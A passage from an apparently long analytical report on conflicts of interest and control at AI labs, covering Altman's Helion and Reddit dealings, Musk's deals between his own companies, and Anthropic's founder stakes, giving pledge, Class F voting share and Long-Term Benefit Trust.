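OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman testified that it gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in the future, and that OpenAI had never bought or received any. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This was narrower than staying out of the deal entirely. He had already asked the board to consider Helion and vouched for the deal, and he remained Helion's chairman.

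The Journal's investigation, which also ran as Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, reported that he later proposed a much larger deal, in which OpenAI would put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round for Helion. The round would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. At the time, Helion was running low on cash and was behind on its commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough in generating energy.

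A funding round sets a price for existing shares as well as new ones. Altman's stake in Helion, worth about $1.65 billion at the old valuation, would have been worth more than $10 billion at the new one, before slight dilution. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of the company for its $500 million.

Altman again stayed out of the formal decision, but everyone assessing the proposal knew he had made it. Some employees who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology would work. Others avoided an internal Slack channel for discussing the investment because they worried that a court might one day read their messages. Directors reviewing a deal may never hear about staff's doubts if staff are afraid to write them down.

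OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, which is the best evidence that its safeguards had some effect. It reached a separate agreement with Helion in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI bets on Altman-backed fusion startup* (2026) reported, from a single source, that the talks concerned an initial 12.5% of Helion's output, equivalent to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. The same source said that Altman had recused himself from the talks and left Helion's board. He later testified that he knew of the agreement but not its details.

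Helion then cited the contract to prospective investors. In June, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion in a round led by Thrive Capital. If Altman still owned close to a third, his stake was worth more than $4 billion. It is unknown how much of that increase came from the OpenAI contract. Helion was also building its first commercial plant, which is due to supply Microsoft from 2028. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI but had no stake in Altman's portfolio.

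The June round also provides a rough check on the price Altman had proposed. If Helion was worth $15.5 billion, OpenAI would have paid $500 million for shares worth about $220 million. Thrive's involvement makes the comparison less reliable, because Thrive is an OpenAI investor and Business Today described it as closely associated with Altman.

Altman's dealings with SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, are harder for a recusal policy to cover. While SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion too. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. OpenAI was not a party to that deal, so its board had nothing to vote on, but Altman's job at OpenAI gave SoftBank a reason to please him. A full recusal would have to bar him from voting on OpenAI's contracts with his own companies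 and from using OpenAI's relationships to raise money for them.

### Reddit, rockets and brain implants

Altman took a direct part in OpenAI's May 2024 deal to license Reddit's content, although he still held a large stake in Reddit, which had listed on the stock market two months earlier. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board had kept the right to approve the final terms, that other people were in the room, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal". He also said the deal grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

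OpenAI's independent directors approved a deal with Reddit that a conflicted executive had negotiated. Because he negotiated it, he had not recused himself in the usual sense. Independent approval can still protect a company if the directors are willing to reject the deal. The board may have made a sensible choice in letting him negotiate, since someone who knows both companies can settle a dispute faster. Reddit's shares rose by about 10% when the companies announced the agreement, a gain of $60 million on a $600 million stake.

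OpenAI was more open about its October 2025 purchase of Software Applications. Its announcement disclosed that an investment fund associated with Altman held a passive stake in Software Applications, named the two other executives who had led the purchase, and stated that independent board committees had approved it.

In the summer of 2025 Altman also approached Stoke Space, a rocket company, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake, partly to build data centres in space. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine. After the Journal asked, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. Altman had an actual conflict of interest even though OpenAI never bought anything, because he was deciding which company to approach.

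In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped found. He sits on its board but holds no equity in it, so he would not gain financially if OpenAI overpaid. But he owes a duty to each company and cannot bargain hard for both, so recusal makes sense there too.

### What OpenAI's board knew

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. His investments were part of the problem. According to the Journal, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his portfolio, and some who voted to remove him felt that without proper disclosure they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors gave a broader reason at the 2026 trial, describing a "pattern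 of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

One dispute concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI launched in 2021 to invest in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outsiders. The public learned in early 2024 that Altman personally was the fund's legal owner. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. Ian Hathaway, who managed the fund's investments, took control of it that spring. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund.

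Both accounts could be true, because a person can legally own the company that runs a fund without being entitled to the fund's profits. But the manager of an ordinary venture fund takes about a fifth of the gains, and this fund held assets of about $325 million by the spring of 2024, against $175 million that investors had committed. The usual share of a $150 million gain would be $30 million. Directors needed to know whether Altman was due that money, and by Toner's account they had not been told enough to ask.

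After Altman returned, a new board commissioned an outside law firm to review his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 that attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI also said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, and it assigned an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers. It has not published the details of the policy, and the committee's findings never became public either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Altman broke the policy by proposing the Helion investment.

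Not all of the other directors and executives are independent of Altman. Brockman owns part of Altman's family office and has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, so a decision about one of Altman's companies would not be independent if Altman stepped aside and Brockman made it instead.

### The inquiries

James Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. He said the committee was investigating whether executives were using money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they had stakes, and cited the Helion proposal. He asked for a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts of interest, and for its current and past policies, by 22 May.

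Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before it listed. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a syndicated Journal article. They also argued that his interests were only partly aligned with OpenAI's financial performance because he owned no direct equity. The arithmetic above supports only part of that argument, because even if Altman had received the 7% of OpenAI that Bloomberg reported in 2024, his percentage stake in Helion would have been more than four times as large, and he would have kept most of the incentive to favour Helion.

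Altman defended himself in court by saying that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Taylor's testimony carries some weight because he has seen disclosures that the public has not, but he also leads the board whose oversight is in question. Helion said that Altman left its board so that the two companies could explore partnerships.

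The political context is relevant when assessing the inquiries. All of the officials were Republicans, they acted while Musk was suing OpenAI, and Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration on cutting government spending. But the main facts they cited came from the Journal, and Altman confirmed the size of his Helion stake under oath.

Neither inquiry had produced a public finding by early December 2026. The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's request. OpenAI had submitted its draft prospectus confidentially in June (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). SEC staff review such drafts in private, so they may have asked about Altman's investments without the public knowing. The question became less urgent on 29 September, when Altman announced the delay to OpenAI's listing (Marketplace, *OpenAI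 delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026). The verdict against Musk did not settle the question. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, its containment of experimental AI systems.

### Deals among Musk's companies

Musk, who accused Altman of self-dealing, has often been on both sides of a deal. His AI lab, xAI, acquired his social network X in March 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The test used for the hypothetical lab also applies to these deals. The ownership figures below are approximate, and most come from press estimates.

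| Deal | His share of the buyer | His share of the seller | His net gain per $100 million overpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla buys SolarCity, 2016 | 22% | 22% | About zero |
| xAI buys X, 2025 | A little over 50% | About 75% | Over $20 million |
| Tesla invests in xAI, January 2026 | Up to 20% | 49% | At least $29 million |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | 42% | 49% | $7 million |
| OpenAI's proposed Helion investment (Altman) | 0% directly | About 31% | About $31 million |

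Musk's incentive to let Tesla overpay for xAI shares was about as strong as Altman's in the Helion proposal. Musk's large holdings reduce such an incentive only when his stakes in the two companies are of similar size.

The fullest legal test of such a conflict was Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar panel company run by Musk's cousins, for about $2.6 billion in stock. Musk chaired both companies, and Tesla shareholders sued, arguing that he had pushed Tesla into rescuing a failing business. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that he had been more involved than someone with his conflict should have been, and it criticised the board for not setting up an independent committee. But it ruled for him because the price was fair, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. Although Musk held equal stakes in the two companies, a Tesla shareholder who owned no SolarCity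 stock would have borne a share of any overpayment and received none of it back.

Tesla invested about $2 billion in xAI in January 2026 and said that it had bought on the same market terms as other investors in the round, which raised about $20 billion. Most of that money came from investors who had no reason to do Musk a favour, which provided an outside check on the price. The decision to invest at all was more contentious. In an advisory vote two months earlier, Tesla's shareholders had cast more votes for an investment in xAI than against it, but many abstained, so directors could reasonably have read the result either way.

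SpaceX's purchase of xAI the following month valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Neither company was publicly traded, but recent private transactions had valued them at about $800 billion and $230 billion. The deal raised SpaceX's valuation by 25% and xAI's by only about 9%. By that measure it did not favour xAI, in which Musk owned a larger percentage than in SpaceX. The comparison depends on the earlier prices being accurate, and Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Musk, had invested in xAI.

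Checking that prices are fair does not reveal a conflict over who gets scarce goods first. In June 2024 CNBC reported that Musk had told the chipmaker Nvidia to send thousands of AI processors meant for Tesla to X and xAI instead. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, the switch did Tesla little harm. But Musk, who judged whether Tesla could spare the chips, owned a much larger percentage of the companies that received them than of Tesla. Tesla shareholders sued him in Delaware that month, claiming that he had diverted staff and resources from Tesla to xAI.

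### A fund manager at Meta

The closest parallel at another lab involves a senior executive rather than the lab's head. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, to help lead its AI work. Friedman ran a venture fund with the investor Daniel Gross that had backed many AI start-ups. Press reports at the time said Meta would buy a stake in the fund.

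If Meta bought one of those start-ups, Friedman could gain as a seller while owning a negligible part of the buyer, as Altman could with Helion. Meta's stake in the fund would return some of any overpayment to Meta, but Friedman would still benefit from any share of the profits he kept as the fund's manager. There is no public evidence that he steered Meta towards a company he had backed. His conflict is potential until Meta considers dealing with one of those companies, when it would need the same disclosure, recusal and review as Altman's.

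## Equal founder stakes mostly pledged to charity: Anthropic

Most of Altman's known fortune lies outside OpenAI, whereas the fortunes that newspapers attribute to Anthropic's seven founders consist almost entirely of Anthropic shares. The Irish Times reported that each founder's shares were worth more than $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading. Each founder has promised to give most of these shares away. Leaders with so much at stake in their own lab may care too much about its share price, and the founders' promise may or may not reduce that risk.

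### Seven nearly identical stakes

The table shows each founder's holding before and after the offering, as Financial Express reported from the amended prospectus. The last column multiplies the remaining shares by $97.17, the first-day closing price.

| Founder | Role | Shares before | Shares after | Value at $97.17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244,173,040 | 240,794,662 | $23.4 billion |
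| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 243,383,850 | 240,005,472 | $23.3 billion |
| Christopher Olah | Leads interpretability research | 242,882,420 | 239,504,042 | $23.3 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242,351,170 | 238,972,792 | $23.2 billion |
| Jack Clark | Leads the Anthropic Institute | 242,271,840 | 238,893,462 | $23.2 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241,408,940 | 238,030,562 | $23.1 billion |
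| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240,637,980 | 237,259,602 | $23.1 billion |

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares at the offering price of $83. Anthropic had first marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and at the $74 midpoint each founder's sale would have raised almost exactly $250 million, so the founders seem to have chosen that amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. At $83, each sale raised about $280 million, for a total of nearly $2 billion.

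Dario Amodei is last in the table, but he comes first if the count includes shares he can vote without owning. Donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants, hold 4,621,120 Anthropic shares that he votes under irrevocable proxies (authorisations to vote someone else's shares). Beneficial ownership includes such shares, so the prospectus put his at 245,259,100 shares before the sale and 241,880,722 after it. He doesn't personally gain when the funds' shares rise in price, so the count without them is the right one for measuring his wealth.

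Press reports differ on how many shares McCandlish owns. Mint reported in October that he owned 231 million, the fewest of the seven, while the later table lists 243.4 million, the second most. Mint used the first public version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, so the later figure replaces it. Financial Express did not explain the change. He is unlikely to have bought 12 million more shares in a few weeks, since they would have cost about $1 billion at the offering price. More probably, the amended filing included shares that the first one had left out, such as shares in a trust. With the new figure, all six other founders hold more shares than the chief executive, rather than five, as was widely reported in October.

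### From 3.2% of Class A to 1.8% of the company

Each founder owned 3.6% or 3.7% of Anthropic's Class A stock before the offering and about 3.2% after it. Those percentages exclude Class N, the mostly non-voting stock held by business partners such as Amazon and Google. The two classes have identical financial rights, so a Class N share has the same claim on the company's value as a Class A share.

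Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Amazon was to own 33.9% of Class N, which amounted to 14.7% of all Anthropic's stock. Class N is therefore about 43% of the company (14.7 / 0.339), and Google's figures lead to the same result. That leaves about 57% for Class A, so 3.2% of Class A is about 1.8% of the company, which agrees with the estimate from Anthropic's market value.

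The fully diluted figure of about 1.3% is lower still because it includes shares that do not exist yet. Staff held options and other awards covering roughly 2.9 billion shares. Amazon also has convertible notes, loans it can exchange for stock, which would raise its holding from about 1.9 billion shares to 3.48 billion if fully converted. The staff awards and Amazon's notes account for most of the gap between the 13 billion shares that existed after the listing and the 18 billion in the fully diluted count.

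### Why the founders hold equal shares

Amodei said on a podcast in 2025 that the founders had split the company fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which relied on reporting by The Information. The article does not give his reasons. One may be that all seven founders had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, so each had a similar claim to be a founder. Another may be that equal shares spared them from judging whose work would matter most before they had built anything.

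The founders' stakes have stayed nearly equal since the founding. Each founder's total includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units, so the awards counted in the prospectus for Dario Amodei were no larger than those for the people who report to him. Daniela Amodei's total also includes awards that belong to her husband. The largest holding in the table is about 1.5% bigger than the smallest, a gap that past gifts or sales could explain.

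An even split among seven founders is unusual, and so is a chief executive who owns less than every other founder. The Next Web put Amodei's stake before the listing at about 2% of the company, one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. The seven-way split explains much of this, but even the founders' combined 1.67 billion shares are only about 13% of Anthropic. Musk alone owned about 42% of SpaceX in February 2026. Anthropic raised enormous sums to pay for computing power, and Amazon and Google together now own more than twice as much of Anthropic as its founders do.

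Equal stakes remove one source of resentment, since no founder can complain that another got richer from their shared work. But none of the founders can act as a financially neutral check on the others, because a decision that adds $10 to the share price makes each of them about $2.4 billion richer on paper. At OpenAI, Altman and Brockman would gain very different amounts from such a decision.

### The 80% pledge

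Amodei announced the pledge in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of AI. He argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic repeated the commitment in its prospectus. As worded, the pledge commits each founder to devote 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic, and no other assets, to philanthropic causes.

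Some of the founders had made smaller pledges long before they were wealthy. In 2010, while a student, Amodei became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their lifetime earnings to charity, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Brown and Clark also took that pledge. Kaplan has recalled that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car ride to an event discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

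The 80% pledge is not legally binding, so no charity could sue for the money if a founder decided to keep everything. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

News reports have valued the pledge very differently because the share price has changed so much. In October, Sataua estimated it at $79.4 billion, based on the price in Anthropic's latest private funding round. A month later the Associated Press put it at $112 billion, using the $83 offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the record price of $122.18 on 3 December, 80% of the founders' remaining shares would have been worth about $164 billion, although the founders had not pledged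 any more shares.

The pledge is separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns. Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund, diluting every shareholder. It says about a fifth of its shares will go to public-benefit purposes, a total that combines the pledge, the fund and the company's matching of employees' donations, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

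### Giving away shares and keeping votes

The founders could give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. By law, private foundations must spend some of their assets every year and disclose their finances in public tax filings, as The New Indian Express noted. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. If a founder put $1 billion of shares into one, the charity that runs the fund would own them, and the founder could not take them back. The founder would have kept the promise in the legal sense, but the shares could stay in the account for years before a food bank or a research group received anything.

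The founder may also keep the votes on donated shares, as Amodei has through proxies. Seven individual holdings, each with about 1.6% of the general votes, add up to roughly 11%. If the founders gave away 80% of their shares without proxies, they would lose about nine of those 11 percentage points, but they would lose none if the recipient funds granted proxies like Amodei's.

The founders would in any case keep their larger source of votes, the Class F share, after the gifts. Sataua reported that founders remain members of the company that holds it as long as they keep at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing. Amodei would have about 47 million shares left after giving away 80%, nearly ten times that minimum. The founders can therefore fulfill the pledge without giving up any control.

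Giving shares away also costs the founders less than the market price. They paid almost nothing for most of their shares, so nearly all the proceeds of a sale would be taxable gain. Donating the shares to charity generally avoids that tax.

### What they have given, and when they can give more

Takvim reported in late November that nobody had yet distributed any of the pledged money. The 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds are probably Amodei's own earlier gifts, since he has the right to vote them. If so, he had given away just under 2% of his original holding, and the 80% pledge would require more than 40 times as much. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said after the listing that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

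The slow start is weak evidence of bad faith, because the founders have agreed to a lock-up, which bars them from selling most of their shares for now. Companies and their banks use lock-ups to stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares straight after a listing. Canelakes reported that the founders' lock-up lasts for 365 days from 18 November 2026, or until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, if that is sooner. Part of their holding becomes eligible for release after around 180 days, in mid-May 2027. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring.

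Restrictions on other holders ease much earlier than those on the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* listed up to 316 million shares that became eligible for sale on the first trading day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at an average of $90.60, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock*. The founders must hold their shares during this selling, so they will bear its effect on the price. A rise in the share price does them little good unless it lasts until at least May.

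The pledge may affect the share price once the lock-up ends. Eighty per cent of the founders' shares is about 1.34 billion, more than the 1.13 billion that Anthropic, the founders and the underwriters put on the market in the offering. Charities would need to sell gradually to avoid driving the price down, so they might raise much less than today's paper value, or more if the company grows.

### The arithmetic of exposure

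Amodei's 237.3 million shares were worth about $23.1 billion at the first day's close. If he carried out the pledge in full, he would keep a fifth of that, about $4.6 billion. The table repeats this calculation at other prices, ignoring tax and the small cost of exercising his options.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Whole holding | The 20% he would keep | Loss on the kept part if the price fell 10% |
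| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, offering price | $83.00 | $19.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.39 billion |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $23.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $17.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 1 December, during trading | $110.76 | $26.3 billion | $5.3 billion | $0.53 billion |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | $29.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $0.58 billion |

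A 10% fall from the first day's close would cost him $2.3 billion on paper, including $0.46 billion from the part he intends to keep. That $0.46 billion is about 25 times what Anthropic paid him in 2025. The part he intends to keep rose in value by $2.3 billion between 25 November and 3 December. Even if he honours the pledge completely, his financial interest in the share price will be much larger than his interest in his pay.

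### Does a giver care less about the price?

A founder who pledges 80% of his shares to charity has less reason to raise their price only if he values money for his chosen causes less than money for himself. Suppose a dollar for the causes is worth *g* times as much to him as a dollar for himself. When his stake rises by a dollar, 20 cents goes to him and 80 cents to the causes, so the gain is worth 0.2 + 0.8*g* to him. If *g* is zero, the pledge cuts his incentive to a fifth. If *g* is one, the pledge changes nothing. If he thinks a dollar does twice as much good at a malaria charity as in his own pocket, *g* is two and the gain is worth 1.8, so he has more reason to want a high share price than a selfish founder with the same stake.

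The pledge may not weaken even the selfish part of the incentive by much. Each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, and economists often model this by assuming that satisfaction depends on the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, a founder whose wealth was all in Anthropic would mind a 10% fall in its value just as much with $4.6 billion as with $23 billion. The assumption may fail for billionaires if wealth above the first billion makes no difference to how they live, but then the founders have pledged money that was not motivating them anyway.

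Giving can also change how much risk a person will accept. If a product launch had an even chance of tripling Anthropic's share price or wiping it out, a founder who cared only about his own comfort would refuse, because losing everything would hurt him far more than tripling a huge fortune would help. A founder thinking only of charity might accept, since the $18.4 billion he planned to give would become $27.7 billion on average. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent advocate of getting rich in order to give, and had also joined Giving What We Can. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. His case shows that intending to give money away does not guarantee caution in making it, though it does not show that the Anthropic founders reason the same way.

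A charitable founder also has good reasons to refuse the gamble. The second $10 billion given to charity probably does less good than the first. Many of Anthropic's early staff also want to spend their wealth on reducing existential risks from AI, according to Takvim, and it would make little sense to increase those risks to pay for reducing them. A founder who believed this would have less reason to rush than an ordinary shareholder, but only if he judged the danger of his own products honestly. He could also persuade himself that the money would do more good than the launch did harm.

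The founders can withdraw the pledge, so its effect depends on whether they expect to honor it. A founder who sees an even chance of withdrawing it expects to keep 60% of his stake on average, three times the 20% that the pledge implies. Outsiders can observe neither that probability nor *g*, so the pledge is poor evidence of how much the founders care about the price.

An irrevocable gift would be a stronger commitment than a pledge, which the founders can reverse. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson told The New York Times. They cannot reverse that transfer. But a giver who cares about the charity's work still has an interest in the share price until the charity sells the shares and puts the money elsewhere.

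### Critics and defenders

Critics doubt that the founders will follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". That precedent is discouraging, though it is weak evidence about these seven people in particular. Soskis also saw reasons for them to do better, because people who expect AI to bring both extreme danger and great benefits should feel more urgency about giving. Amodei, Brown and Clark made pledges independently of the 80% promise, which is some evidence of their commitment, but giving a tenth of one's earnings is much easier than giving away $18 billion.

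WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) noted that sceptics have criticised Amodei for pushing ahead quickly with a technology whose dangers he warns about. People who think Anthropic should not be building such systems have little reason to be reassured by its founders' charitable pledges. Defenders argue that somebody will build them anyway, and that it is better for the profits to reach the poor than to stay with seven families. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work influenced many of these donors, called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

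People also disagree over who should choose the causes. Musk, whose company owns a rival lab, responded to Anthropic's plans by recommending that it give shares directly to the public. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warned that charities tend to reshape their programmes to fit the available funding, which can leave other causes neglected. Her concern applies especially to groups that work on AI safety and policy, which are among the most likely recipients of the founders' money. Until the founders choose, any group that hopes for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

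## Voting control without matching ownership

Anthropic's founders can give away four-fifths of their shares and keep a majority of the general votes, because that majority comes from a special share with no financial value. A trust holds another special share. Other labs also give control to people or bodies that own less than half of the company. Meta and SpaceX attach extra votes to their founders' shares, and OpenAI lets a charity choose the directors.

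| Holder | Part of the company's value | What the holder controls | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 14% | About 61% of votes | Spring 2025 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | About 42% | About 79% of votes | Before the 2026 listing |
| Anthropic's seven founders | About 13% together | About 61% of general votes, if they act together | November 2026 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | None | Four of seven board seats | November 2026 |
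| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Every board seat at OpenAI Group | October 2025 |

### Ten votes a share

Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and runs its parent company Meta, holds Class B shares with ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public have one vote each. In spring 2025 he had roughly 340 million shares and everyone else had about 2.2 billion. He owned a little under 14% of the company but had about 3.4 billion votes, against about 2.2 billion for the other shareholders.

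A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can keep a majority of the votes with just over 9.1% of the company, if everyone else's shares carry one vote each. If she owns a fraction *x*, she has 10*x* votes to their 1 − *x*, so she has a majority when *x* is more than one-eleventh. Zuckerberg could sell about a third of his shares before falling to that threshold. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, so the extra votes disappear.

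Facebook tried to get around this limit in 2016, after Zuckerberg promised to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime. The company planned to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they already owned. Zuckerberg could then have given away all his new shares, two-thirds of his holding, without losing any votes. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before the trial.

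Musk has more voting control at SpaceX, which owns xAI, than Zuckerberg has at Meta. His supervoting shares gave him about 79% of the votes before SpaceX listed in 2026, and The Straits Times reported that the listing concentrated power with him.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Zuckerberg has a fixed number of votes, so Meta can dilute his voting power by issuing more shares. Anthropic's Class F share instead has however many votes make up 50.1% of the total. After the listing, Anthropic had about 7.4 billion Class A shares, so the Class F share needed slightly more than 7.4 billion votes. If the company issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company calculates this number on the date it sets for each vote.

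The next table shows roughly how value and general votes were split after the listing, with percentages calculated from holdings reported in the prospectus and the press.

| Holder | Part of the company's value | General votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class F share | None | 50.1% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 13% | 11% |
| Other Class A shares | 44% | 39% |
| Class N shares | 43% | None |

Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Some suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing, which could give them influence that their shares do not, though Zinner notes that having such rights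 doesn't prove anyone has used them to apply pressure.

The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder, including Dario Amodei, has one vote. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote in the company. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews.

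The members do not have to vote their own Class A shares the same way. Financial Express put each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total votes, so three founders who lost an internal vote could cast about 4.8% against the other four. They would still lose, because the Class F share carries a majority of the votes by itself.

Lichtenberg explained that if no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share follows the Class A vote. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while the Class A votes split 70 to 30 in favour. The Class F votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes. Because ordinary shareholders decide when the founders have no majority, the founders have a reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

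As founders leave, fewer people can direct the share.

| Founders left in the LLC | Votes needed for a majority |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

Two people could thus direct 50.1% of the votes. If the group has fewer than three members for 90 consecutive days, the share begins to expire. Libnanews reported that Anthropic buys the share back for nothing after a further 450 days. The whole process would take almost eighteen months. Class A would then have all of the general votes, and a founder who still owned 3.2% of Class A would have 3.2% of them.

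The end of the Class F share would also divide the directors into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* With seven directors, a hostile bidder who won every available seat would need at least two annual elections to get a majority. As long as the trust elects four of the seven, though, a bidder could not get a majority through ordinary elections, so the three-year terms would matter most if the trust's share had ended too.

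The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared Anthropic's plan with the one used by Palantir, a data-analysis company. When Palantir listed in 2020, it gave its three founders a class of stock that raises their combined share of the votes to just under half, as long as they keep a minimum number of shares. Anthropic's founders get slightly more than half, not counting their own shares. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

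### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its Class T share. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 because directors ordinarily answer to the stockholders who elect them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the company wanted its directors to have incentives to balance profit with its public purpose when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust elected one of five directors in December 2023 and has had the right to elect a majority since February 2026.

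The trust does not run the company, set its strategy or vote on general shareholder matters. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. This was still true after the company filed to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

The trust can change who sits on the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous. They could not order him to stop, but they could ask the board to intervene and, if it refused, replace the Class T directors. The new majority could then block the release or replace him. By then the model might already be public, so the power may be more useful as a threat, because directors who know that the trustees can replace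 them have a reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously.

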